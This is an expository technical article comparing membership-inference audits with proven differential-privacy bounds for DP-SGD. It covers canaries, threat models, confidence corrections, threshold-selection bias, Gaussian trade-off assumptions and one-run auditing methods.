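# Comparing membership-inference estimates of privacy with differential-privacy bounds

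## Differential privacy, private training and membership inference

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any single record in its input. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have since applied it to real data. In machine learning the input is a training set and the output is a trained model. The limit matters because models memorise parts of their training data, so someone who can query a model can sometimes tell whether a particular email or medical image was in that data.

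A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data, and its success gives a second way to quantify privacy. A differential privacy proof sets an upper limit on leakage without running any attack, while an attack measures how much one attacker actually learned. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, compared the two for logistic regression and neural networks and found that the proofs permitted far more leakage than known attacks could extract. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, attacked a private training method with data built for the purpose to find out how small its privacy parameter could possibly be, a procedure called auditing.

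### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. Let $M$ be a randomised algorithm, for instance a training procedure. It satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The formula also holds when the two datasets are swapped, so the presence of a record cannot make any outcome much more or much less likely.

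If delta is zero, epsilon caps the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome with and without a given record. At epsilon 1 the cap is about 2.7, so an outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance without the record has at most a 2.7 in 10,000 chance with it. At epsilon 8 the cap is about 3,000, and the same outcome's chance can rise to nearly 30%. By Bayes' rule, the cap also limits how much an attacker's beliefs can change. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion that a record is present can reach at most 2.7% at epsilon 1 and 97% at epsilon 8. Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* gives an intermediate example, in which a 10% suspicion can rise to 94% at epsilon 5.

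Ted also works through a survey in which the exact epsilon is easy to find. Each respondent tosses a coin and on heads tells the truth about using illegal drugs. On tails, the respondent tosses again and answers yes or no according to the second toss. A drug user says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The calculation is short because there are only two possible outputs to check, whereas nobody can list the possible outputs for a neural network with millions of parameters.

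Delta allows for exceptions to the privacy guarantee that epsilon sets. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) explains its usual size with a worst case in which each record, when present, has probability delta of triggering an output that could not occur otherwise. An attacker could then identify, on average, $\delta n$ of $n$ records with certainty, which is why the standard advice is to keep delta well below $1/n$. With 50,000 records and a delta of $10^{-5}$, the expected number is 0.5, which is not obviously low enough. The Gaussian noise used in private training does not fail in this all-or-nothing way. It satisfies the definition of differential privacy at every positive delta, with a larger epsilon for a smaller delta, so an epsilon means little without its delta.

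Reports of epsilon should also state how they define neighbouring datasets. Some analyses let neighbours differ by the replacement of one record, which Ponomareva and colleagues describe as a roughly twice as strong guarantee at the same epsilon as one based on adding or removing a record. In a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, adding or removing a number shifts the total by at most 1, while replacing one can shift it by 2. The choice of what counts as a record can matter far more. If one person contributes up to 20 training examples, a guarantee of epsilon 2 per example becomes epsilon 40 for that person.

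There is no agreement on how large an epsilon is acceptable. A common rule of thumb, which *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) repeats for synthetic data, treats values up to 1 as strong, values up to 10 as reasonable, and anything higher as weak or empty unless other evidence, such as an audit, supports it. People accept larger values to get better accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in which the best accuracy was 60% at an epsilon of about 1. Getting above 80% took an epsilon of about 8, and models trained without privacy exceed 99%. Modi, Balaji and colleagues therefore openly state the hope that the real leakage of a model with a proven epsilon of 8 corresponds to a much smaller epsilon.

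### One step of private training

Ordinary training repeats a small step thousands of times. Each step takes a few records, computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the model's error on them grows fastest), and moves the parameters the opposite way. An unusual record can have an enormous gradient and noticeably change the model. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes the step to prevent this. The version in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) works as follows.

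1. Sample a batch. Each record enters independently with probability $q$, so the batch size varies around an expected value $L$.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch, and clip it: if its length exceeds a threshold $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by $L$ and move the parameters against the result.

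Written out, with $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\bar g_i$ for the clipped gradient of record $i$,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{L}\Big(\sum_{i\in B_t}\bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big).$$

After clipping, one record can shift the sum by at most $C$ in any direction, and the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$. With $\sigma=4$, the largest possible shift is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is hard to detect in a single step. At $q=0.01$, the record is also used in only about 100 of every 10,000 steps, and an attacker does not know which ones.

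Abadi and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of adding noise once, to the finished model, because nobody has a useful, tight account of how a network's final parameters depend on one record. Without one, the noise would have to be large enough for the worst case, which would ruin the model.

### The accountant

Each noisy training step leaks a little information, and the leakage adds up. A procedure called a privacy accountant keeps a running total. The total at the end of training is the proven bound, an epsilon that the training procedure will not exceed at the chosen delta.

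The simplest privacy accountant adds up the epsilons and deltas of the training steps. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that this gives epsilons above 10,000 for accurate neural networks. Epsilons that large provide no meaningful guarantee. Better accountants use the fact that each step's privacy loss is random, so the losses partly average out over many steps. Abadi and colleagues tracked the moments of that random loss. For 10,000 steps at $q=0.01$, $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, their method gives an epsilon of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier general theorem.

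So one training run can have several proven bounds, and a lower bound does not make the model safer. Jayaraman and Evans point out that the choice of analysis does not change the noise, and that actual privacy depends only on the noise. If a developer uses a tighter analysis to justify adding less noise, the model leaks more at the same stated epsilon.

The result of Abadi and colleagues also fixes how the bound moves with the training settings. Within a certain range of epsilon, and up to a constant, it grows as

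$$\varepsilon\;\propto\;\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Doubling the noise halves the bound. Doubling the expected batch size on the same dataset doubles it, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by about 1.4. Each of these is a claim about the proof. Whether the leakage itself moves that way is a separate matter.

### Membership inference as a game

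Researchers usually define membership inference as a game based on a coin flip. In the version in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), a challenger trains a model on part of a data pool, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a record from inside or outside the training set. The attacker gets the record and access to the model, and guesses whether the record was in the training set. The attacker's success rate measures how well the attack works on an ordinary record in an ordinary dataset.

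Differential privacy has to hold for the worst record in the worst dataset, so audits use a worst-case version of the membership-inference game. Nasr and colleagues divide this game among three roles. A crafter chooses a dataset $D$ and one extra record. A trainer flips a coin to decide whether to train on $D$ or on $D$ with the record added. A distinguisher examines the result and guesses which dataset was used. In their simplest attack, the distinguisher computes the model's loss on the extra record (how badly the model predicts its label) and answers "member" if the loss is below a threshold, because models tend to do better on records they were trained on.

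Each round yields only one right or wrong guess, so the auditor runs many rounds and calculates two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of rounds with the record present in which the attacker answers "member". The false-positive rate is the share of rounds with the record absent in which the attacker answers "member". Changing the threshold to raise the true-positive rate also raises the false-positive rate.

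Both rates matter because accuracy alone can hide a leak. Against a CIFAR-10 model with a proven epsilon of 4, the simple attack of Nasr and colleagues had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Its accuracy was therefore 50.75%, barely better than random guessing, yet about nine in ten of the examples it labelled as members were members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued on similar grounds that attacks should be judged by their true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates, 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure.

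A property called post-processing connects membership inference to the definition of differential privacy. No calculation on the output of a differentially private algorithm can weaken its guarantee, provided the calculation does not use the private data again. The attacker's guess is one such calculation. If the training procedure has a small epsilon, the true-positive and false-positive rates must therefore be close together for every attacker, so rates that are far apart rule out a small epsilon. A formula converts the measured rates into an epsilon.

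### Canaries and threat models

The extra record in the audit game is called a canary. Its presence in the training data should be easy to detect. A random photograph from the same source as the other training records may hardly change the model, so auditors prefer a record that is mislabelled, out of place, or optimised to have a detectable effect.

What the attacker may see, know and alter is the threat model. Nasr and colleagues tested six, from the weakest attacker to the strongest:

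| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Outputs of the final model | Nothing; the canary is a random record |
| Static poisoning | The final model | One crafted record |
| Intermediate poisoning | Every intermediate model | One crafted record |
| Adaptive poisoning | Every intermediate model | One record, crafted anew as training goes on |
| Gradient attack | Every intermediate model | The canary's gradient itself |
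| Dataset attack | Every intermediate model | The canary's gradient and the rest of the dataset |

The standard proof for DP-SGD covers the bottom row. It adds up the privacy loss from each step, as if the trainer published the model every time, because no other way to calculate the total is known for deep networks in general. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, point out that most developers release only the final model. The main exception is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and receive its updates. The more usual case is the last-iterate setting, which Modi and colleagues call "hidden state". They also distinguish canaries in input space, where the attacker alters a record such as the pixels of an image, from canaries in gradient space, where the attacker sets the gradient directly.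 The older labels "black-box" and "white-box" blur these distinctions, and papers use them inconsistently.

### Three quantities

Behind the proof and the attack there is a fact about the training procedure itself. For a fixed delta, Modi and colleagues write it as

$$\varepsilon^{*}(\delta)=\log\;\sup_{D,D'}\;\sup_{S}\;\frac{\Pr[M(D)\in S]-\delta}{\Pr[M(D')\in S]},$$

where the search runs over all neighbouring datasets and all sets of outputs. This is the true privacy parameter, the smallest epsilon for which the guarantee holds. An audit tries one pair of datasets, or a few, and one way of reading the output, so it can only find a value at or below the maximum. A proof has to cover every pair and every reading, and it may overshoot. Hence the order:

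$$\text{audit lower bound}\;\le\;\text{true privacy parameter}\;\le\;\text{proven bound}.$$

The left inequality holds only at a stated confidence, say 95%, because the auditor estimates the rates from a limited number of rounds. It also needs a proper statistical correction, without which the figure is only an empirical estimate and can exceed the true value. Modi and colleagues note that well-known audits with nearly matching numbers relied on shortcuts that sometimes give up formal correctness. The right inequality holds only if the proof is sound and the code does what the proof describes. An audit lower bound above the proven bound is therefore strong evidence of a bug. Annamalai and colleagues list finding bugs as one of the two main uses of auditing, along with estimating leakage.

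The true privacy parameter also depends on the threat model. Hiding the intermediate models can only lower it or leave it unchanged, because an attacker who sees every model can ignore all but the last. For the same reason, a lower bound from a weak attacker remains valid against a strong one, though it may be a poor estimate of the true parameter for the strong attacker.

Nobody can directly compute the middle quantity, the true epsilon, for a neural network. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that finding the tightest epsilon of an arbitrary algorithm is intractable, and they call it hopeless to measure privacy definitively by experiment, because no auditor can anticipate every future attack. Audits and proofs can only place the true epsilon within an interval, which can be wide. For the CIFAR-10 model with the proven epsilon of 4, the simple attack gave an audit lower bound of 0.31.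 The true epsilon might be close to 0.31, which would make the proof very pessimistic, or close to 4, which would mean the attack is weak. Nasr and colleagues closed the interval in another experiment, at a proven epsilon of 2 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, by giving the attacker every power in the bottom row of the table. A gap usually remains when the attacker has access only to the final model's outputs. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, narrowed this gap by starting training from parameters chosen to help the attacker. For a proven epsilon of 10, they obtained estimates of 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10.

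One lower bound from an attack and one proven upper bound seldom determine the actual privacy loss between them. But an auditor can change the noise, the batch size or the number of steps and measure again. Jagielski and colleagues suggested that the way an attack's success varies with such settings could point theorists to effects worth explaining. It is still unclear how much an auditor can infer about the actual privacy loss from the two bounds and how they change.

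## How attack results become an estimate of epsilon

An audit measures an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates, and a simple formula converts them into an estimate of epsilon. Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from how auditors allow for chance, how they choose the attack's threshold, and whether they extrapolate to error rates too small to measure.

### From two rates to an epsilon

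The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs, so it covers the set of models on which the attacker answers "member". With the canary in the data, the trained model falls in that set with a probability equal to the true-positive rate (TPR). Without the canary, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting both into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{TPR}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta .$$

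The definition also covers the models on which the attacker answers "non-member", with the two datasets swapped. This gives a second inequality, in which FNR is the rate of missed members, 1 − TPR:

$$1-\mathrm{FPR}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR}+\delta .$$

Solving each for epsilon and keeping the larger answer gives the standard conversion, as Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, write it:

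$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\max\left\{\log\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}},\;\log\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FNR}}\right\}.$$

If an attack has a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and delta is small enough to ignore, the first term is log 30, or 3.4, and the second is log(0.99/0.70), or 0.35. Most of the evidence of a leak comes from the attack's "member" answers, which are uncommon but nearly always right.

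Many papers on membership inference report only the difference between the two rates, called the membership advantage. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, found the matching limit by adding the two inequalities together:

$$\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}\;\le\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The limit is about 5 percentage points at epsilon 0.1, 46 points at epsilon 1 and 96 points at epsilon 4. An older limit, $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, exceeds 100 points at epsilon 0.7, so it rules out nothing at that epsilon or above. The newer limit cannot be improved when delta is zero, because the coin-toss survey about drug use reaches it exactly. The survey's rates of 75% and 25% differ by 50 points, which is the limit at an epsilon of log 3.

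Estimating epsilon from the advantage alone discards information, though. The attack with a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1% has an advantage of 29 points, which implies only that epsilon is at least 0.6. Using both rates shows that epsilon is at least 3.4. A paper that compares a measured advantage with its theoretical limit can therefore make a serious leak look mild.

The conversion from separate rates does not have this defect. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues rely on a theorem of Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, which shows that, conversely, a procedure is differentially private if every possible attack on every pair of neighbouring datasets obeys the inequalities. An auditor who knew the exact rates of the best attack on the worst pair could therefore put them into the formula and get the true privacy parameter.

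### Allowing for chance

In practice the auditor has counts, not exact rates. Suppose the auditor trains $k$ models with the canary and $k$ without it, each with fresh randomness. The number of errors on each side then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a biased coin. The usual correction, named after Clopper and Pearson, replaces each observed error rate with the highest true rate that the count leaves plausible. For $x$ errors in $k$ trials, this is the rate at which $x$ or fewer errors would still occur with a probability of 2.5%. In terms of the quantile function of the Beta distribution, with $\gamma = 0.05$,

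$$\bar p=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\gamma}{2};\;x+1,\;k-x\right).$$

The auditor calculates this limit for false positives and for missed members, then puts both limits into the conversion formula. Each limit is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so the audit lower bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

The table shows the corrected epsilon for the attack with observed rates of 30% and 1%. That attack's raw epsilon is 3.4 regardless of how many models the auditor trains. The last column shows the corrected epsilon for a flawless attack.

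| Models per side | Highest plausible FPR | Lowest plausible TPR | Corrected epsilon | Corrected epsilon for a flawless attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.6% | 23.7% | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 27.2% | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 29.1% | 3.2 | 7.9 |

Most of the loss comes from the false positives. With 200 models per side, a false-positive rate of 1% means two false positives, which are compatible with a true rate more than three times as high. The same effect explains the low figure that Nasr and colleagues obtained with their simplest attack on CIFAR-10. A detection rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2% give a raw epsilon of 2.1. If those rates came from 17 detections and 2 false positives in 1,000 rounds each, the correction would reduce epsilon to about 0.3, close to their audit lower bound of 0.31.

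The last column of the table has a simple formula behind it. If an attacker makes no false alarms in $k$ trials, the highest plausible false-positive rate is about $3.69/k$, where 3.69 is the logarithm of 40. The corrected epsilon is then about

$$\log\frac{k}{3.69}.$$

Because of the logarithm, certifying each additional unit of epsilon takes 2.7 times as many models. An epsilon of 8 takes about 11,000 models per side, and an epsilon of 10 about 81,000, even if the attacker never makes a mistake. So when an auditor trains 200 models per side and reports a value near 4 against a proven bound of 8, the gap may be due entirely to the small number of models.

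The raw figure is especially unreliable when it is based on only a few events. Modi and colleagues worked out an extreme case in which one false alarm and 11 detections give a raw epsilon of log 11, or 2.4, which the correction reduces to zero. Training more models does not help if the counts stay that low, because the ratio depends only on the counts until $k$ reaches about a million.

### Bayesian estimates

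The Clopper–Pearson correction bounds the two error rates separately, then uses the worst plausible value of each. The resulting lower bound on epsilon is valid but looser than necessary, because two independent estimates are rarely both that far off in the same direction.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues model the two rates jointly instead. They start with a standard uninformative prior for each rate (the Jeffreys prior) and update it with the observed counts to get a probability distribution over pairs of rates. For each value of epsilon, they add up the probability of all the pairs that differential privacy allows at that value. These sums give a probability distribution for epsilon, and its 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% interval.

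In one example, an attacker detects 65 of 100 members and raises 25 false alarms on 100 non-members. Separate Jeffreys intervals for the detection and false-alarm rates give an epsilon between 0.30 and 1.49, while the joint calculation gives 0.52 to 1.27. On image and text models, with 1,000 samples, the joint intervals were 34% to 40% narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals. In a simulation with a weak attack, the joint method needed about 500 samples to reach the precision that Clopper–Pearson reached with about 1,500.

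The Bayesian method does not make up for too little evidence. For the most exposed records in a CIFAR-10 model with a proven bound of 10, Clopper–Pearson put epsilon anywhere from zero to infinity, and the Bayesian interval ran from 0.15 to 6.4. The upper end applies only to what this attack would show with unlimited data, so a stronger attack could exceed it. Clopper–Pearson limits how often an auditor who repeats the procedure will overshoot, whatever the true rates are, whereas a Bayesian interval gives a probability that depends on the prior.

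The choice of confidence interval changes the estimate of epsilon even when the attack makes no errors. For 2,000 trials, half of them with the canary, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues calculate an epsilon of 5.6 with two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, 5.81 with one-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals and 6.25 with one-sided Jeffreys intervals. They describe all three as having 90% confidence.

### Choosing the threshold on the same models

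Each threshold on an attack's score, such as the loss on the canary, gives another pair of true-positive and false-positive rates and therefore another epsilon. Calculating the corrected epsilon at every threshold and reporting the largest can overstate epsilon, because it favors thresholds where chance raised the estimate.

Picking the best threshold after seeing the results invalidates the correction, which holds for a threshold fixed in advance. Among hundreds of thresholds, some will look good by chance on this particular set of models, and taking the maximum favors those. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect in a simulation. They drew scores from two Gaussians a known distance apart, so they knew the true value, then calculated a 95% lower bound and repeated this 10,000 times per setting.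 A valid lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits, but with the best threshold picked, it did so in up to 19.4%.

With the Gaussians two standard deviations apart, the failure rate rose from 1.8% with 100 samples per side to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. With 10,000 samples per side, a company that had implemented its training correctly could fail such an audit almost one time in five.

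There are several valid ways to choose a threshold:

- **Holdout.** The auditor chooses the threshold on some of the models and calculates the epsilon on the others. Jagielski and colleagues did this in 2020.
- **Bonferroni correction.** The auditor lists $m$ thresholds in advance and divides the permitted failure probability by $m$. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 models per side, the running example falls from 2.7 to about 2.3.
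- **A uniform band.** The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of error that holds at all thresholds at once, $\sqrt{\log(2/\gamma)/2k}$. With 1,000 models per side it is 4.3 percentage points, which swamps a false-positive rate of 1% and cuts the example to about 1.6.
- **K-fold selection.** The auditor splits the scores into, say, five parts, chooses a threshold on each part in turn and tests it on the other four. The largest of the five results is valid if each test uses a fifth of the permitted failure probability.

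Dorseuil and colleagues recommend K-fold as the default and say the auditor must choose the method before seeing the scores. Trying all four methods and reporting the highest estimate would bring back the same bias.

Dorseuil and colleagues then recalculated three earlier audits, rerunning one experiment from each. One audit was by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, and the other two were new attacks on the standard training method. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) set the canary's gradients directly and observed every step. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025) also inserted gradients but looked only at the final model. The table gives the averages over 16 repetitions, first with the original choice of threshold and then with whichever valid method did best.

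| Audit | Proven bound 1 | Proven bound 4 | Highest bound shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr, Hayes and colleagues | 0.54 → 0.04 | 3.11 → 1.84 | 6.83 → 5.38 (bound 8) |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 0.63 → 0.16 | 3.47 → 2.74 | 9.14 → 8.06 (bound 10) |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | 0.72 → 0.49 | 3.31 → 3.01 | 7.11 → 6.60 (bound 8) |

The correction makes the largest relative difference where the proven bound is small. In the first row, where the proven epsilon is 1, the uncorrected estimate is over half the bound, but the valid estimate is close to zero.

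Bias does not account for all of the reduction. In the simulation, the valid methods overestimated epsilon in fewer than 0.5% of audits when 5% was permissible, so they are more cautious than necessary, and better ones should exist. Newer valid methods can also improve on older ones. For the audit of Jagielski and colleagues, replacing the holdout with K-fold selection raised the estimate by 16% to 40%.

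Modi and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion in August 2026, using smaller audits. In most of their experiments they trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without. Estimates from a valid holdout test were often three to ten times weaker than those from the usual convention, and a Bonferroni correction often reduced the estimates to almost zero. They report that their comparisons between training methods came out the same way under every convention, even though the size of the estimates changed. So a published "lower bound" may be only an empirical estimate. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues called their own choice of threshold "technically not valid" but noted that it had become common.

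### Assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve

The direct conversion uses only the error rates that the auditor observed. A second convention fills in the rest of the curve. Each attack score gives a range of thresholds, and the trade-off function describes the lowest rate of missed members possible at each false-positive rate. If the training procedure behaves exactly like a Gaussian mechanism, this function has a known shape with one unknown, mu, the distance between two Gaussians with unit variance:

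$$\mathrm{FNR}=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR})-\mu\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. One measured pair of rates is then enough to determine mu:

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR})-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FNR}).$$

To convert mu into an epsilon, the auditor picks a delta and solves the following equation, in which $h$ is half of mu and $r$ is epsilon divided by mu:

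$$\delta=\Phi(h-r)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(1-\Phi(h+r)\bigr).$$

In the running example with 1,000 models per side, the corrected rates were 1.8% false positives and 72.8% missed members, and the direct conversion gave an epsilon of 2.7. The same rates give a mu of about 1.48, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 7 at a delta of $10^{-5}$. The larger epsilon describes how the attack would perform with a threshold so strict that false alarms occurred about three times in 100 million, and an auditor with 2,000 models has no observations near that rate.

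If the true curve is Gaussian, the Gaussian conversion's gain over the direct one is legitimate. Every point on the curve then has the same mu, so the auditor can measure mu where data are plentiful and avoid the direct method's logarithmic ceiling. In one attack on MNIST models in gradient space, Modi and colleagues estimated epsilon at 3.5 with the direct conversion and 24.4 with the Gaussian one, using the same held-out models.

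If the curve is not Gaussian, the result can be badly wrong. In the coin-toss survey, the rates of 75% and 25% give a mu of 1.35, which the Gaussian formula converts to an epsilon of about 6.2 at a delta of $10^{-5}$. The true epsilon is 1.1. Nobody would audit a survey this way, but someone with only the measured rates could not detect the mistake.

Private training uses Gaussian noise, which makes the assumption more reasonable there. A sequence of Gaussian steps has a Gaussian trade-off curve if the attacker sees every step, and a central limit theorem extends this approximately to many small steps of other kinds. Modi and colleagues point out that the exact result fails when training draws random batches or hides the intermediate models, both of which are common. The central limit theorem does not solve the problem of hidden models, because its proof assumes that the attacker sees every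 step.

Their counterexample is a half-and-half mixture. Suppose a training step uses the record with probability one half and adds standard Gaussian noise. Without the record, the output follows $\mathcal N(0,1)$. With it, the output follows $\mathcal N(0,1)$ half the time and $\mathcal N(1,1)$ the other half. The ratio of the two probability densities at an output $x$ is

$$\frac12+\frac12\,e^{\,x-1/2}.$$

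This ratio never drops below one half, however low the output, because the step may have skipped the record. For two plain Gaussians, the ratio goes to zero as the output falls, so no value of mu can make the two cases agree. An auditor who measured the mixture would infer a mu of 0.44 at a false-positive rate of 50% and 0.69 at a rate of 1%.

Hiding a step produces the same mixture. Suppose the first step draws a random number unrelated to the data, the second uses the record only if that number is positive, and only the second step's output is published. An attacker who saw the random number would know whether the output could depend on the record, but an attacker who sees only the output faces the half-and-half mixture.

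Modi and colleagues' audit of 1,000 MNIST models, half of them trained with the canary, shows how the two conventions combine. Choosing the threshold on all the models, which is invalid, and assuming a Gaussian curve gave an epsilon estimate of 4.01. Choosing the threshold on half the models reduced this to 2.31. Dropping only the Gaussian assumption gave 1.44, and making both changes gave 0.89. Comparing each estimate with a proven bound would lead to a different conclusion.

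### Many canaries in one training run

All the methods so far train a new model for every guess, which is infeasible for a large model. Auditors can instead insert many canaries into one model's training data and attack each of them. The guesses then share one draw of noise and one training history, so a quirk of that run can affect them all. The Clopper–Pearson correction assumes independent trials, so it no longer applies. Before 2023, auditors who used a single model mostly treated the guesses as if they came from separate models.

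Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 separate models with estimates from a shortcut that draws 10, 100 or 1,000 samples from each model. For typical records in privately trained CIFAR-10 models, the results were almost identical. For the most exposed records, 100 samples per model still worked, but drawing every sample from a single model gave a large error. For models trained without privacy, the shortcut significantly underestimated the leakage. These comparisons support using the shortcut in some settings but don't prove that it is valid.

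*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) proves that attack results from a single training run can give a statistical lower bound on epsilon.

1. Prepare $m$ canaries and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and the rest of the data.
3. Give each canary a score that should be higher if the model trained on it.
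4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses among the $r$ guesses made.

When delta is zero, Bayes' rule limits the probability that any guess is correct to $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. This limit holds even for someone who knows which of the other guesses were correct, so it applies even though the guesses share a training run. The number of correct guesses is therefore stochastically no larger than the number of heads in $r$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. If the auditor sees more correct guesses than the coin would plausibly produce at some epsilon, that epsilon is too small. A positive delta adds at most $2m\delta$ to the probability of seeing that many correct guesses.

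For example, 90 correct guesses out of 100 give an estimated epsilon of log 9, or about 2.2, and a lower bound of about 1.6 with 95% confidence. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 give a lower bound of only about 3.5. The largest epsilon the audit can support still grows only logarithmically, but with the number of canaries instead of the number of models.

In their main experiment, Steinke and colleagues put 5,000 canaries into a CIFAR-10 model, set the canaries' gradients directly and observed every training step. Their estimates of epsilon were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, against proven bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at the bound of 8. Steinke and colleagues also tried different numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which is another form of the threshold problem, as they acknowledged. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the experiment,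 choosing the number of guesses in a valid way lowered the estimate at a bound of 4 from 2.04 to 1.67.

The remaining gap comes mainly from how the audit models leakage, not from chance. The coin with bias $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ describes the worst procedure with a given epsilon, one that leaks equally about every record, like the coin-toss survey. With Gaussian noise, most canaries get an ambiguous score and only a few get a revealing one. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, observe that earlier one-run methods give estimates below the proven bound even for the basic Gaussian mechanism, where that bound is known to be exact, so the gap in that case must come from the audit.

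To remedy this, Xiang and colleagues use the whole trade-off function of the audited procedure instead of a single epsilon and delta, and they account for the auditor's abstentions. An auditor who releases only the most confident guesses is taking the top of a ranked list, which should be more accurate than an average guess. Xiang and colleagues calculate how much more accurate, using the statistics of ranked samples, and report tight results for several private algorithms, including Gaussian noise with random batches. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, also in 2025, used trade-off functions without the ranking. In Dorseuil and colleagues' repetition, this method gave an epsilon estimate of 5.18 at a proven bound of 8, or 4.39 with a valid number of guesses.

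Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, dispense with guesses. A yes or no discards how far a score was from the threshold, so they use the scores themselves. At each training step they measure how far the noisy gradient points in the canary's direction, then add up the measurements over $T$ steps and divide by $\sqrt T$. In the notation used for DP-SGD, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$ and a record enters a batch with probability $q$, the scores approximately follow

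$$\mathcal N(0,\;\sigma^2C^2)\quad\text{without the canary},\qquad \mathcal N\!\left(\sqrt T\,qC,\;\sigma^2C^2+q(1-q)C^2\right)\quad\text{with it}.$$

The auditor estimates the two means and variances from the scores, finds all the values that are plausible given the data, and reports the smallest epsilon that any of them gives. On CIFAR-10 with a proven bound of 8, this gave an estimate of about 6.7. In the same comparison, the method of Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri gave about 4.7, and the method of Steinke and colleagues gave about 3.3.

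The improvement depends on a model of the scores that is exact only if the canary's gradient always has the maximum length and the other records contribute nothing in its direction. Agrawal and colleagues guarantee the first condition by using a canary whose gradient is zero except in one coordinate, and they checked the second by experiment. They also show that treating a finite sum as Gaussian introduced an error of about a thousandth of delta in their setting. This use of a Gaussian is much better supported than fitting a curve to one pair of error rates, but it requires access to every training step, so it can't be used when only the final model is available.

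### Why chance has to decide membership

In every valid audit described so far, a coin toss or the auditor's choice decides whether a canary is in the data. Someone auditing a finished model often can't control what it was trained on. Comparing records that the developer trained on with similar records from elsewhere is the obvious substitute, but it can produce a high epsilon for a model that leaks very little about any individual.

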